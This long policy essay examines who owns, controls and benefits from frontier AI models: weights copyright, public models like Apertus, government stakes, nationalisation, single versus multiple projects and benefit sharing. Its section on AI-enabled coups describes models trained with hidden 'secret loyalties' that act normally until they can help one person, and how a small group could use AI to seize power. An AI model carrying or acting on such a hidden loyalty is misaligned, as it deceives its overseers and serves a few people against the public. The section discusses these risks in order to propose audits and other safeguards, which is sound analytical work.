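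Contractors can hold copyright in work that the government pays for. This matters for AI because contractors run sixteen of the Department of Energy's seventeen national laboratories, including Argonne, the planned home of the Solstice machine. Most of the scientists there are not federal employees. Under the standard clause in civilian federal contracts, the government gets a permanent, free licence to use and adapt copyrighted software that a contractor writes for it. But an agency that wants to distribute copies to the public has to negotiate for that right.

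Patents follow similar rules under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980. Before then, the government usually kept the patents on inventions it had funded. By a widely quoted count, it held about 28,000, and companies had licensed fewer than 5% of them. Congress decided that inventions would reach the market sooner if the inventors' employers owned them. The act lets universities, non-profits and small businesses keep the patents on inventions they make with federal money, and later presidents extended the policy to large companies. The government keeps a free licence to use each invention or have others use it on its behalf.

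The government also keeps "march-in" rights. An agency can force the patent holder to license an invention to others if, for example, the holder is not taking steps to bring it into use or is not meeting a health or safety need. No agency used this power in the law's first four decades. In 2023 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) refused to use it for Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that university researchers invented with federal money. Campaigners complained that Americans paid several times as much for Xtandi as patients in other rich countries, but the NIH replied that the drug was widely available.

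March-in rights cover inventions, so they would not give an agency a model's weights, its training data or the unwritten knowledge of the staff who trained it.

### Who owns the weights?

It is unclear whether anyone can hold copyright in model weights. American copyright requires a human author. It covers the training code, which people write, but a computer calculates the weights. A developer could argue that its staff shaped the weights by choosing the data and the model's design. An opponent could answer that no person chose any of the billions of numbers. American courts have not settled the question.

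Paying for the training run would not settle who owns the model either. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the work of compiling a telephone directory did not earn copyright, because the listings lacked originality. By the same reasoning, the estimated $490 million xAI spent training Grok 4 does not by itself give the company copyright in the weights. European law separately protects databases that take substantial investment to assemble, but it is uncertain whether weights qualify.

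Developers of closed models avoid the problem by keeping the weights on computers they control. Trade secret law then protects the weights against theft, and contracts limit what customers may do. Possession therefore matters more than legal ownership, so a ministry that pays for a model should require the contractor to deliver the weights, the training code and a record of the data.

### Four precedents

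Governments have funded important technologies before, with very different results for the public.

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, cost American taxpayers about $2.7 billion in 1991 prices. Other governments and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, also contributed. In 1996 the project's leaders agreed to publish new stretches of DNA sequence within 24 hours, so that no participant could keep them private. A competing company, Celera, sold access to its own sequence data. The economist Heidi Williams later compared genes that Celera had held for a time with genes that had always been public, and estimated that Celera's restrictions had reduced later research and product development by 20–30%. Publication increased the data's use, although companies have earned most of the money from products based on it.

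The US military built the satellite navigation system GPS and still runs it. Anyone with a receiver can use the signal without paying or asking permission, but the US government controls the system. Until 2000, it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one. Foreign users could do nothing about that, which was one reason European states built Galileo.

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine gave the public much less control. NIH scientists helped design it, and in 2020 the US government committed about $1 billion to its development and $1.5 billion to the first 100 million doses, or about $15 each. Moderna kept ownership of the vaccine and sold about $36 billion worth of it in 2021 and 2022. When the government stopped buying doses for everyone, the company set a list price of about $130 a dose. It paid the NIH $400 million to use a patented technique. The public did get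 a vaccine very quickly, which was the main purpose of the spending.

The public paid for all atomic research but had access to almost none of it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about atomic weapons and fissile material secret by default and gave the federal government a monopoly on the material. Britain had shared its research and sent scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the act cut it off from most of the results.

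| Project | Who controlled the result | Who could use it | Who earned money from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | Nobody, once the data were public | Anyone | Companies that built on the data |
| GPS | The US government | Anyone with a receiver | Makers of receivers and services |
| Moderna vaccine | Moderna | Patients, through governments and insurers | Moderna, with a payment to the NIH |
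| Atomic research | The US government | The government and cleared contractors | Contractors, through fees |

All four depended on public money, so the sponsors' aims explain the differences better than the funding does. Scientists wanted genome data that everyone could check and reuse, while the army wanted a weapon that no enemy could copy. People who expect the US government to build frontier AI mostly expect it to do so for national security, so atomic research is the closest precedent for such a project. For a model meant for schools and hospitals, the genome project is a more realistic guide.

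### Apertus, a public model

Switzerland has already built a public language model on the genome project's terms. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025 in two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights of both, along with the training code, copies of the model saved during training, and instructions for rebuilding the training data. Anyone may use the model, including for business.

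The developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens from more than 1,000 languages. About 40% of the text was in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh, which commercial developers have little reason to prioritise. The model's developers left out websites whose owners had told AI companies not to collect their pages, even where older copies were available.

The larger version took about 6.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, twice as many as DeepSeek-V3 and about one seventy-fifth of Grok 4's total. The run used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips and about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost $12 million at $2 per chip-hour. Like DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure, that estimate leaves out salaries and earlier experiments. The Swiss state already owned the machine, Alps, which cost about 100 million Swiss francs and serves many other scientific projects.

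In its developers' tests, the 70-billion-parameter version roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size, released a year earlier, on general knowledge. It was weaker than the best open-weight models at mathematics and programming. That is a respectable result for the money and enough for translation or simple questions about public services, but the model is well short of the frontier.

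Apertus belongs to the Swiss public only in a loose sense. The universities decide what to train next, and Swiss voters have no direct say. Anyone in the world can use and adapt the weights on the same terms as a Swiss citizen. Swisscom, a telecommunications company majority-owned by the Swiss state, sells access to business customers, but other companies can host the model too. The public receives no income from the project.

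### The case for public AI

Supporters of public AI want governments to provide systems like this on a larger scale. In a Foreign Policy essay, reproduced on Schneier on Security, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that a publicly funded model could serve as a common platform for small businesses and non-profits. They think the state could afford this because it would not need to own the chip factories, data centres or applications. They concede that a public model might improve more slowly and be of lower quality, but would accept that in return for wider access. They also do not want to rely on charities, because donors and leaders can change their minds, as happened when OpenAI moved away from its non-profit origins.

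In its white paper *Public AI*, the Public AI Network (2024) sets three conditions for a system to count as public. People must have access to it free or at cost, the public must have ultimate control over it, and its funding must sustain it and prevent private owners from closing it off later. The network argues that building public systems would let a society choose the direction of AI, which regulation can only slow. It also expects a cheap public model to keep private companies' prices down.

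A system can be publicly funded without meeting all of these conditions. Apertus meets the first, at least for anyone with suitable hardware or a host. It hardly meets the second. It partly meets the third, since nobody can withdraw published weights, but keeping the model up to date takes new money each year. GPS also meets the first and third far better than the second. Public control of a technical project is difficult to arrange because most citizens will never follow a dispute about training data. In practice, it means control by a legislature or an agency that acts for them.

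Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who works in the AI infrastructure business, made the most detailed practical objections in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He was responding to a 2024 Vanderbilt University paper proposing that the US government build its own chips, data centres, models and applications. He considers staffing the biggest obstacle. The paper argued that a public programme would attract lower-paid employees who believed in its mission, which he calls absurd given what the leading companies pay. He adds that money alone would not solve the problem, because the best researchers also want a clear mission and a workplace that supports them.

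Lockwood also thinks the Vanderbilt paper overlooks how much governments and companies already share. The industry depends heavily on open-source software that anyone can help develop, and federal agencies have long built supercomputers through contractors. In his fuller notes, he rejects the idea that the government should train its own frontier models for safety research. He calls competing directly with the largest companies "not tractable" and very expensive even for a state.

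His objections are strongest against a public rival to OpenAI or Anthropic and weaker against a modest public model. Apertus shows that public universities can find enough skilled people to train such a model, and Schneier and Sanders do not ask the state to own the whole supply chain.

One of Lockwood's doubts also looks weaker now. He asked when a major technology company had ever withheld a critical product from the government over a political difference. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military uses of Claude, which led to its dispute with the Defense Department. Whichever side was right, a government that relies on a private model may have to negotiate over how the model is used.

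### Has the public already paid?

Some people argue that the public should have a share in AI even when companies pay for all of the training. The Public AI Network points out that AI methods grew out of decades of publicly funded research, and that developers trained their models on books, articles and interviews by millions of people. Senator Bernie Sanders makes the same argument in his office's press release *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, saying that when a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in it. This argument applies even if private funding continues to cover training costs.

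This is a strong argument for sharing the income but a weaker one for ownership. A pharmaceutical company also builds on public research, and society normally collects its share through taxes. A novelist who learned to write by reading library books owns the novel. An AI model trains on far more text than a novelist reads and can compete with the people who wrote it, so they have a better claim on the model than the library has on the novel. But that claim belongs first to the writers. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the authors had a legal complaint about the copying but no general right to share in the model.

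Another difficulty is that people all over the world wrote the training data, but an American fund would pay only Americans. A Kenyan journalist whose articles helped to train Claude would receive nothing from it.

Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the Cato Institute, objects to the comparison with the oil funds of Norway and Alaska because those funds hold revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled, Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. The world's books and web pages had no collective owner before AI companies used them. Those who think the public deserves a return could instead support a tax, which would raise money without requiring a decision about ownership. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Amodei has suggested funding income support through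 taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains.

### The government as a shareholder

Governments can also take a stake in an AI company and leave it to build the models. The Trump administration has taken stakes in other industries on an unusual scale. It has acquired them in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

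The best-known case is the chip maker Intel. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9% of its shares for $8.9 billion. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026), $5.7 billion of this was in grants the government had awarded but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion came from a programme called Secure Enclave. Intel had expected most of this money without giving up shares. The deal shows that a state can demand ownership in return for a subsidy, but also that ownership isn't automatic, since the original grants gave taxpayers no shares.

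The government's investment in Intel has been very profitable on paper. By June 2026 it was worth about $50 billion, according to Reuters columnist Mike Dolan. The government received no seat on Intel's board. It can buy another 5% of the company if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories, as Straight Arrow News' *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* reports. The government probably has more influence than these formal rights suggest, since Trump publicly called for the chief executive's resignation only days before the deal.

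In the takeover of U.S. Steel, the U.S. government took a "golden share", which lets it veto decisions such as plant closures but gives it no ordinary stake in the profits. A similar share in an AI developer could let a state block the sale of the company or the transfer of its models' weights abroad, without giving taxpayers any of the profits.

#### The talks with OpenAI

*OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*, published by The Decoder, reports that the two had been discussing a stake for more than a year by June 2026. Trump told reporters that month that the American public could become "a partner" in the industry. Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI's executives suggested each leading American AI company give 5% of its shares to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which invests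 the state's oil wealth. The Financial Times described the talks as early, and its sources thought the plan might need an act of Congress. DeHaven says that no federal fund of this kind exists and that the president cannot create one by executive order.

The 5% stake in OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion in July. It would be worth $62.5 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation at which OpenAI raised money in November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). If a fund paid out 5% of that each year, every American would receive about $9. Adding 5% of Anthropic, at a valuation of about $2 trillion, would raise the payment to about $24. These payments would be a token return for now, though they would grow if the companies did.

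When asked about government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic in a TIME interview that autumn, Trump said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. CoinGape also cites a source who told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration. In late November Trump said he had thought about a stake in Nvidia and that it was "probably not too late", according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). By early December the government had not announced a stake in any of the three companies.

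#### The Sanders bill

Senator Sanders would go much further. His June 2026 bill would make large AI companies give half of their shares to a public fund. The bill's summary, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, sets the threshold at $200 million of annual AI revenue and covers data centres, AI computing and advanced robotics as well as model developers. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI operations. That would be extremely difficult for Google or Microsoft, which run AI and other services on the same machines.

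Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would nominate them from a list from Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would vote the fund's shares to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. With half the votes, they could block any decision that needed a shareholder majority, but they would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one. But shares don't always bring control of an AI company. The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI with about a quarter of the shares because it appoints the directors, so the commission would need a way around that right.

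Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year, which is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. The bill would forbid the fund to sell shares, so he expects the money to come from dividends. But companies pay the same dividend on every share. To pay the fund $350 billion, they would have to pay another $350 billion to the private owners of the other half. The total of $700 billion a year is close to what the hyperscalers planned to spend on all their data centres and equipment in 2026. Companies could hardly pay that much while expanding at their current pace, and Sanders has acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit. The early payments would probably be far below $1,000.

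He also claims in his press release that companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would get the shares for nothing, so it would lose no invested money. But the fund's value would fall with the share price, and so would the payments people had come to expect.

According to Roll Call, the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed another, which would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). This bill is also unlikely to pass. It would give the federal government no ownership, but more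 direct power over training and access than half the shares would.

#### India and Sarvam

India may ask for shares in return for computing power. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, cites reports that the government could take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a start-up it gave the use of 4,096 chips for six months. At $2 per chip-hour, that computing time would be worth about $36 million, so the state has a plausible claim to some return. Kalash was writing in July, when the deal was only a possibility, and does not give the stake's exact size or voting rights.

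| Shareholding | Status | Deciding on training | Holding the weights | Setting the terms of access | Receiving the income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stake in Intel, 9.9% | Agreed in August 2025 | No, as Intel makes chips | No | No | A share of gains and any dividends |
| US stake in OpenAI, 5% | No deal by early December 2026 | Probably not | No | Probably not | 5% of gains and any dividends |
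| Sanders's fund, 50% | Introduced in June 2026, unlikely to pass | Could block some decisions | No | Could block some decisions | Half of any dividends |
| US stake in Nvidia | An idea Trump raised in November 2026 | No, as Nvidia's main business is chips | No | No | Would depend on its size |
| Indian stake in Sarvam | Possible, according to reports in July 2026 | Probably not, if small | No | Probably not, if small | A small share |

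Even the largest of these stakes would not give the government a copy of a model, because owning shares in a company does not give a shareholder the right to take its property. Citizens would get cheaper access only if the company agreed to it or the state had enough votes to require it.

### Shareholder, customer and regulator

Kalash supports limited public stakes but warns that a state cannot credibly be a company's shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once. It might investigate the company less aggressively or favour it when awarding contracts. He thinks AI companies could offer small stakes to protect themselves from strict regulation or a forced break-up, either of which may cost them more than giving up a few percent of their shares. The Decoder warns that a government with shares in a failing developer would have a direct reason to rescue it with taxpayers'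 money.

This conflict would grow with the size of the stake. Suppose regulators could delay a risky model, but the delay would reduce the developers' share prices by 10%. A fund that held 5% of OpenAI would lose about $6 billion. Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, twice its planned yearly payout, and each person's payment would eventually fall by about $100. Voters who received the payments might then oppose the safety decisions that the commission was meant to make.

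To avoid this, Kalash would put the shares in a separate fund, away from any ministry that regulates AI companies or buys from them. The fund would have few or no votes. It would either have no board seats or give them to independent trustees with a purely financial task. The government would also promise no rescue and no exemption from competition law. These rules would reduce the conflict, but they would also remove most of the public's say. Sanders, by contrast, wants the votes so that the public can refuse a development it considers harmful.

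Kalash also proposes asking for specific benefits in return for public support. These could include cheap computing for universities, access for outside safety researchers, and a duty to keep essential public services running. A developer could also place critical parts of a model's infrastructure in escrow, with an independent party that would release them under agreed conditions. If the escrow included the weights and the developer went bankrupt, a hospital service that depended on the model could move to another host, a protection that a 5% shareholding would not provide.

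## Would public or pooled control spread power or concentrate it?

When a government buys into an AI company or takes over its models, power moves from executives to officials. This spreads power if the officials answer to voters and other developers can still compete, but concentrates it if the government ends up with the only advanced system and few outsiders know what it can do. Supporters and opponents of public control disagree mainly about which outcome is more likely.

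### The case for public control

In May 2026 the economists Taimur Baig, of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, argued that states should nationalise parts of the AI industry, as they have done with nuclear weapons and central banks. In a DBS podcast episode about their article, *AI and National Interest with Dr. Anthony Annett*, Baig gives their reasons as public safety, strategic importance, fair distribution and a "common imperative".

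In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) replied to Baig and Annett. By his account, they fear that attackers could use advanced AI to disrupt power grids or design a lethal pathogen. Like AI, nuclear technology has both peaceful and destructive uses, and states control it. Baig and Annett also fear that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others are building systems that whole economies may soon depend on. They expect such economic power to become political power, and they think public ownership would limit this.

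Public funding could also give voters some influence over how developers build AI. *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, an essay on Schneier's website, compares a federally funded model to a public option in health care. Officials would decide how to train and deploy the model, under political oversight. Private developers could still sell their own models, but they would have to match its price, quality and ethical standards. This version would spread power, because it adds a developer without removing any.

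Schneier and Sanders (2026) go further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that the founders of both companies promised to develop AI more responsibly than Google or Meta would, but were then co-opted by market incentives. If so, replacing the executives would change little if the incentives stayed the same. But the proposal to nationalize the companies depends on investors turning away, and in November investors were still eager to buy Anthropic's shares.

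A single public project might also be more careful. Suppose a developer is two months ahead of its closest rival and finds a fault that would take three months to fix. Fixing it first would lose the developer its lead, so it has a strong reason to release the model anyway. If the two had merged, they could fix the fault without worrying about each other. One project would also have fewer computer systems to defend against spies, and intelligence agencies could help defend them. Security matters whoever controls the model, because a thief who copies the weights can ignore any rule about their use.

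### The case against it

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies, and "soft" nationalisation through shares or profit-sharing deals. He sees markets as a way to discover which ideas work, because companies try many and drop the failures. If the government co-owned AI systems, officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He would rather deal with concerns about AI through broad taxes and general regulation. Kalash argues that nationalisation in the wider sense has already begun, through equity stakes, subsidies and dependence on government contracts.

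Khanna expects state-run developers to be slower and to produce less capable, though perhaps safer, models. He also rejects the comparison with nuclear power, because governments can guard reactors and track uranium, while AI models and know-how have already spread across borders, partly through free Chinese models. His argument is strong for existing models but weaker for the next frontier model, because training that model still takes a data centre too large to hide easily.

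Khanna accepts that the safety argument has some merit for the most capable models, and says the state must "hold the keys" to the few systems that could cause a catastrophe. He would keep chip makers and application developers privately owned and have governments require testing, independent audits and reports of serious incidents. He and the two economists therefore disagree more about whether the state needs to own the most dangerous systems than about whether it should control them.

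A more serious objection is that governments already command armies and police. A company that abuses its power can lose customers, and a court can enforce a judgment against it. A government that ran the only frontier project could use its AI to watch or punish people who might object, and could classify the evidence.

Elected oversight can also be very weak in a secret project. Only a few congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died, as Bostrom notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Such secrecy is a realistic concern, since participants in the IAPS workshop estimated a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control a successful government project.

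Companies may have their own reasons to welcome government intervention. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) reports Alex Karp's claim that OpenAI and Anthropic began to talk about such intervention to shift their legal liabilities and secure their finances. Karp is hardly a neutral source, since he is the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to governments, and the newspaper notes that neither Amodei nor Altman speaks of nationalisation. But if a company passed its liabilities to the state and kept control of its models, the public would take on the costs and gain little power.

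### One Western project or several?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, is the most detailed comparison of a single project with several competing ones. It concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this conclusion is very uncertain.

Merging the Western developers would end most of the racing between them, although teams inside the project might still compete. It would also end their rivalry over safety, in which they examine one another's systems for faults and publish research to look more responsible. Government rules might reduce the harmful racing without a merger.

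The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. A larger lead gives the leader more time to stop and test, so speeding up American development could make it safer. Suppose American developers are 12 months from a dangerous capability and Chinese developers are 18 months from it. If pooling all American chips cut the American time to eight months, the lead would grow from six months to ten. But if China pooled its own chips in response and needed only 13 months, the lead would shrink to five. It might also be hard to pause an American project when necessary if politicians had justified it as a way to beat China.

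Combining frontier AI projects into one would concentrate power in several ways. The combined project would have more resources than any of the separate ones. Fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. With no competitor, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems widely or cheaply, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the government, since a president can supervise one project much more easily than five.

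Rules could offset some of this. For example, many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them, and the law could bar the project from lobbying. Forethought considers these protections weaker than real competition, because a company that stops serving its customers loses them to a rival, whereas a government can simply change its policy. Its researchers had seen no plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the limits on it.

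A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to spend on securing them. But spies would have a stronger reason to attack it and would probably start earlier. A very large project might be easier to infiltrate than several small ones because it would have more staff and buildings. The government could instead help several companies protect their models, or require them to.

The researchers say they would change their minds if only a single project could be secure enough, if regulation couldn't restrain competing companies, or if China lacked the chips to respond. Their view also depends on their estimate that AI has a less than 10% chance of escaping human control with disastrous results. Someone who thought this much more likely would worry more about racing and less about concentrated power.

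Two developments have since strengthened the case for a single project. By late 2026, the United States had responded to racing mainly with voluntary commitments, so regulation had done less than Forethought hoped. Chinese developers were also still short of advanced chips. But the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic counts against a single project, because it suggests how much pressure an administration might put on the staff of a project it controlled.

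Rising costs don't have to lead to a single project either. Forethought points out that if revenue is more than twice the cost of training, two projects can split the revenue equally and both cover their costs. By late 2026 Anthropic's revenue alone was several times the cost of a frontier developer's R&D compute. Revenue must also pay for inference and staff, so the real margin is smaller, but the market can clearly support more than one developer.

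Forethought thinks the design of a project matters more than the number of projects. For example, a single central project could be limited to pre-training and safety tests, and required to share models almost as good as its best with private companies. Several separate projects could each need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

Another proposed rule would make a leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more operations. At the central published rates of progress, the buyers would be about eight months behind. The rule would limit a leader's advantage even if AI research suddenly sped up, because it caps the gap in effective compute.

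### How a small group could seize power

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the most extreme danger of concentrated control, a coup staged with AI systems that surpass the best human experts in skills such as strategic planning, weapons development and hacking. Leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials would be the most likely to attempt one, and they could succeed even in an established democracy.

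Anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. If AI systems did most of these people's work and obeyed only the coup's leader, the leader would no longer need their consent.

A developer could also give a model a secret loyalty by training it to behave normally until it had a chance to help a particular person. If the army and the ministries then adopted the model, that person would have hidden influence over all of them. Davidson and colleagues expect such loyalties to be hard to detect.

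The other risk Davidson and colleagues identify is exclusive access, where a few people could use superhuman systems to plan, persuade and hack while everyone else had only ordinary ones. They say this could happen if one project got far ahead of the others, or if a few people inside a leading project kept its best systems to themselves. Leaving development to a private company therefore wouldn't prevent it by itself. But a national project would be especially risky, because the head of state would control both the armed forces and the best AI.

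As safeguards, they propose that AI projects set and enforce rules against misuse, have auditors look for secret loyalties, and share their frontier systems with several other parties. They also propose that governments adopt principles for their own use of AI, supervise frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Suppose an army buys its AI from three suppliers, and each has an independent 5% chance of having hidden a loyalty in its product. The chance that at least one product is compromised is 14%, compared with 5% for a single supplier. But the chance that all three are compromised is only about 0.01%, so the army could almost certainly still rely on at least one of its systems. The protection would be weaker if the suppliers trained their models on one another's answers, since a hidden loyalty might spread from one model to the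 others.

Having several suppliers protects the public better against a disloyal developer than against the public's own government. When Anthropic refused the Defense Department's demands, the department could turn to other developers. A president who wants help with something illegal needs only one supplier to agree. To guard against that, legislators and courts would need to be able to check how the government uses AI, whoever owns the models.

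Nobody has staged a coup with advanced AI, so this argument rests on what future systems could do. But audits and strict access rules would also help against spies and ordinary misuse, so they are worth having even if a coup is very unlikely.

### Bostrom's widely held companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a compromise between private and public control, which he calls open global investment. One or more companies would develop AGI and let people, funds and governments around the world buy their shares. The host country, probably the United States, would set safety rules and could block a dangerous model. It would also promise not to nationalise the companies or tax away their profits.

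The companies could issue shares with different voting rights, such as Bostrom's three classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If a company had 900 million one-vote shares, 99 million 10-vote shares and one million 1,000-vote shares, the holders of one-vote shares would receive 90% of the profits but have only 31% of the votes. The holders of 1,000-vote shares would receive 0.1% of the profits and have 35% of the votes. Broad ownership would therefore not spread control unless the 1,000-vote shares were widely held too. Bostrom wants both profits and votes to be widely distributed, but he also suggests giving the 1,000-vote shares to founders and other key parties.

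Bostrom compares the result to a "dual veto", because both the company and the government would have considerable power, whereas in a national project the government could go ahead alone. But he expects AI to develop too quickly for ordinary regulation, so he suggests the government might place its own representatives inside the company. The more closely the two worked together, the less independent their vetoes would be.

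Foreign investors would need some assurance that the host would keep its promises. Bostrom suggests treaties and spreading data centres across several countries so that no government could seize them all. He also describes a technical safeguard: foreign governments could hold cryptographic keys to data centres in the host country. For example, nine governments could each send a regular signal, and the data centres would keep running as long as at least four did so. Shutting them down would then require any six governments to withhold their signals.

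These protections against seizure could make it harder to enforce safety rules. If the company kept copies of its weights in several countries, the host government might be unable to stop a dangerous model quickly. Shareholders would also have a financial reason to oppose a pause in development. Bostrom wants political and business leaders to invest so that they will defend the company against seizure, but they might also defend it against regulation.

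Bostrom thinks his proposal would be easier to set up than the main alternatives. Investors would pay for it, unlike a national project or an AI version of CERN, and it could use existing company law. He also doubts that an international laboratory with staff from so many countries could keep its models secret. Intelsat, which tied votes to investment, is closer to his proposal, but he would let individuals and companies invest as well. None of these arrangements would prevent rival projects by itself. The Soviet Union, for example, responded to Intelsat by building its own system, Intersputnik.

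The choice of members could matter even more for AI than it did for satellites. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build AGI might in effect become a world government if progress became fast enough. Countries outside a multinational project would then be governed by decisions they had no vote on.

### Would the rich control such a company?

The main objection to Bostrom's model is that wealthy people can buy more shares. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth. Bostrom replies that a national project would be even less equal, because it would exclude 95.8% of the world's population.

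He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people own a project equally and everyone else owns nothing, then

Gini = 1 − *p*

Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so an American project would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for global share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. By this measure, a project shared by the United States and the EU, which together have about a tenth of the world's people, would be roughly as equal as share ownership. A project shared by the EU, Canada and Australia, as Leicht proposes, would have a coefficient of about 0.94.

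The comparison works better for income than for control. All shareholders receive part of the income, but a group with just over half the votes can decide everything. Many shareholders also let fund managers vote for them. Bostrom notes that three of these managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about 25% of the votes in the largest American companies. He compares them to elected representatives, but each citizen has one vote, while savers influence fund managers mainly by moving their money, and richer savers have more to move.

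Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for people too poor to invest, but at Anthropic's valuation of about $2 trillion, a 1% stake would cost $20 billion, roughly 15% of Kenya's annual output. Taxes on the profits would spread the income further, but people in poor countries would benefit only if the governments that collected the taxes chose to share the revenue.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November brought this model a little closer. But the company sold only about a 5% stake, and the US government has not promised to leave it in private hands.

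Supporters of national shareholdings in AI companies have to decide which countries' publics they mean. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026), a post on a trade law blog, asks whether the argument for public shares applies only to the US government or to other governments as well. If the aim is democratic control, people in other countries who depend on the same models also have a claim to it.

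### Who may use the strongest models?

In 2026 Anthropic decided that its privately funded Claude Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release and restricted access on security grounds.

In June, Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models after a directive from the US government, apparently the one against Fable 5 that prompted Leicht's plan for a multinational project. The government could decide who used these models even though it had not paid for them. *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* (Lee, 2026) describes how such a suspension could affect people abroad. A bank's AI assistant might stop working while a customer was checking a suspicious payment, and a hospital or public agency could face worse problems.

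Public funding doesn't determine who gets access either. Switzerland published the weights of its Apertus model for anyone to use, while the US government kept its atomic research secret. If a public project trained a model as good at hacking as Mythos, officials would have the same security reasons to restrict it, and the citizens who had paid for it might never be allowed to use it.

Public control could still improve how decisions to restrict a model are made. A law could require whoever makes them to give reasons, warn essential services in advance and let users appeal to an independent body. It could apply equally to companies and government laboratories.

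### How could countries share the benefits?

Countries could also benefit from advanced AI without any control over its development. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three approaches. AI companies and the states that host them could give other countries access to finished systems, share the money that AI brings in, or share the resources needed to develop AI, such as computing and data.

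The best way to help a poor country depends on the goal. Money can help without giving the country any influence over the technology. Computing power and training data can help it build its own models, but that takes skilled staff and a long time. Access to an existing model is much quicker to arrange but leaves the country dependent on the provider, unless the provider also releases the weights.

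Sharing income would not yet raise much money. At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, 1% of Anthropic's revenue would be about $680 million a year, or about $1 for each of the nearly 700 million people who live in extreme poverty. The money would go further if a government spent it on internet connections or a medical service that many people could use. Dennis and colleagues consider basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development promising, low-risk places to start.

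Some sharing may happen without any agreement. By early 2025, people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. But someone without a computer or a reliable connection gains little from a free chatbot. Dennis and colleagues warn that the benefits may reach poorer countries late.

Security and politics limit more ambitious plans, because a shared system might have dangerous capabilities and leading states may not want to help potential rivals. Leading states could offer access to countries that accept safety rules, which would give those countries a reason to cooperate. But Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could also use the offer to threaten other countries, and the June suspension showed how quickly a country can lose access. Countries can avoid that problem by using older models with published weights.

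### Five arrangements compared

The table shows who would usually hold each power. Contracts can divide the powers differently, as Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI does. A government can also buy shares in any of the companies without gaining control of their models.

| Arrangement | Deciding on training | Holding the weights | Setting the terms of access | Receiving the income | What would make it accountable |
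|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing companies | Each company, within the law | Each company | Each company, unless a government intervenes | Each company's owners | Customers must be able to switch developers, and regulators must be able to inspect and stop a dangerous model. |
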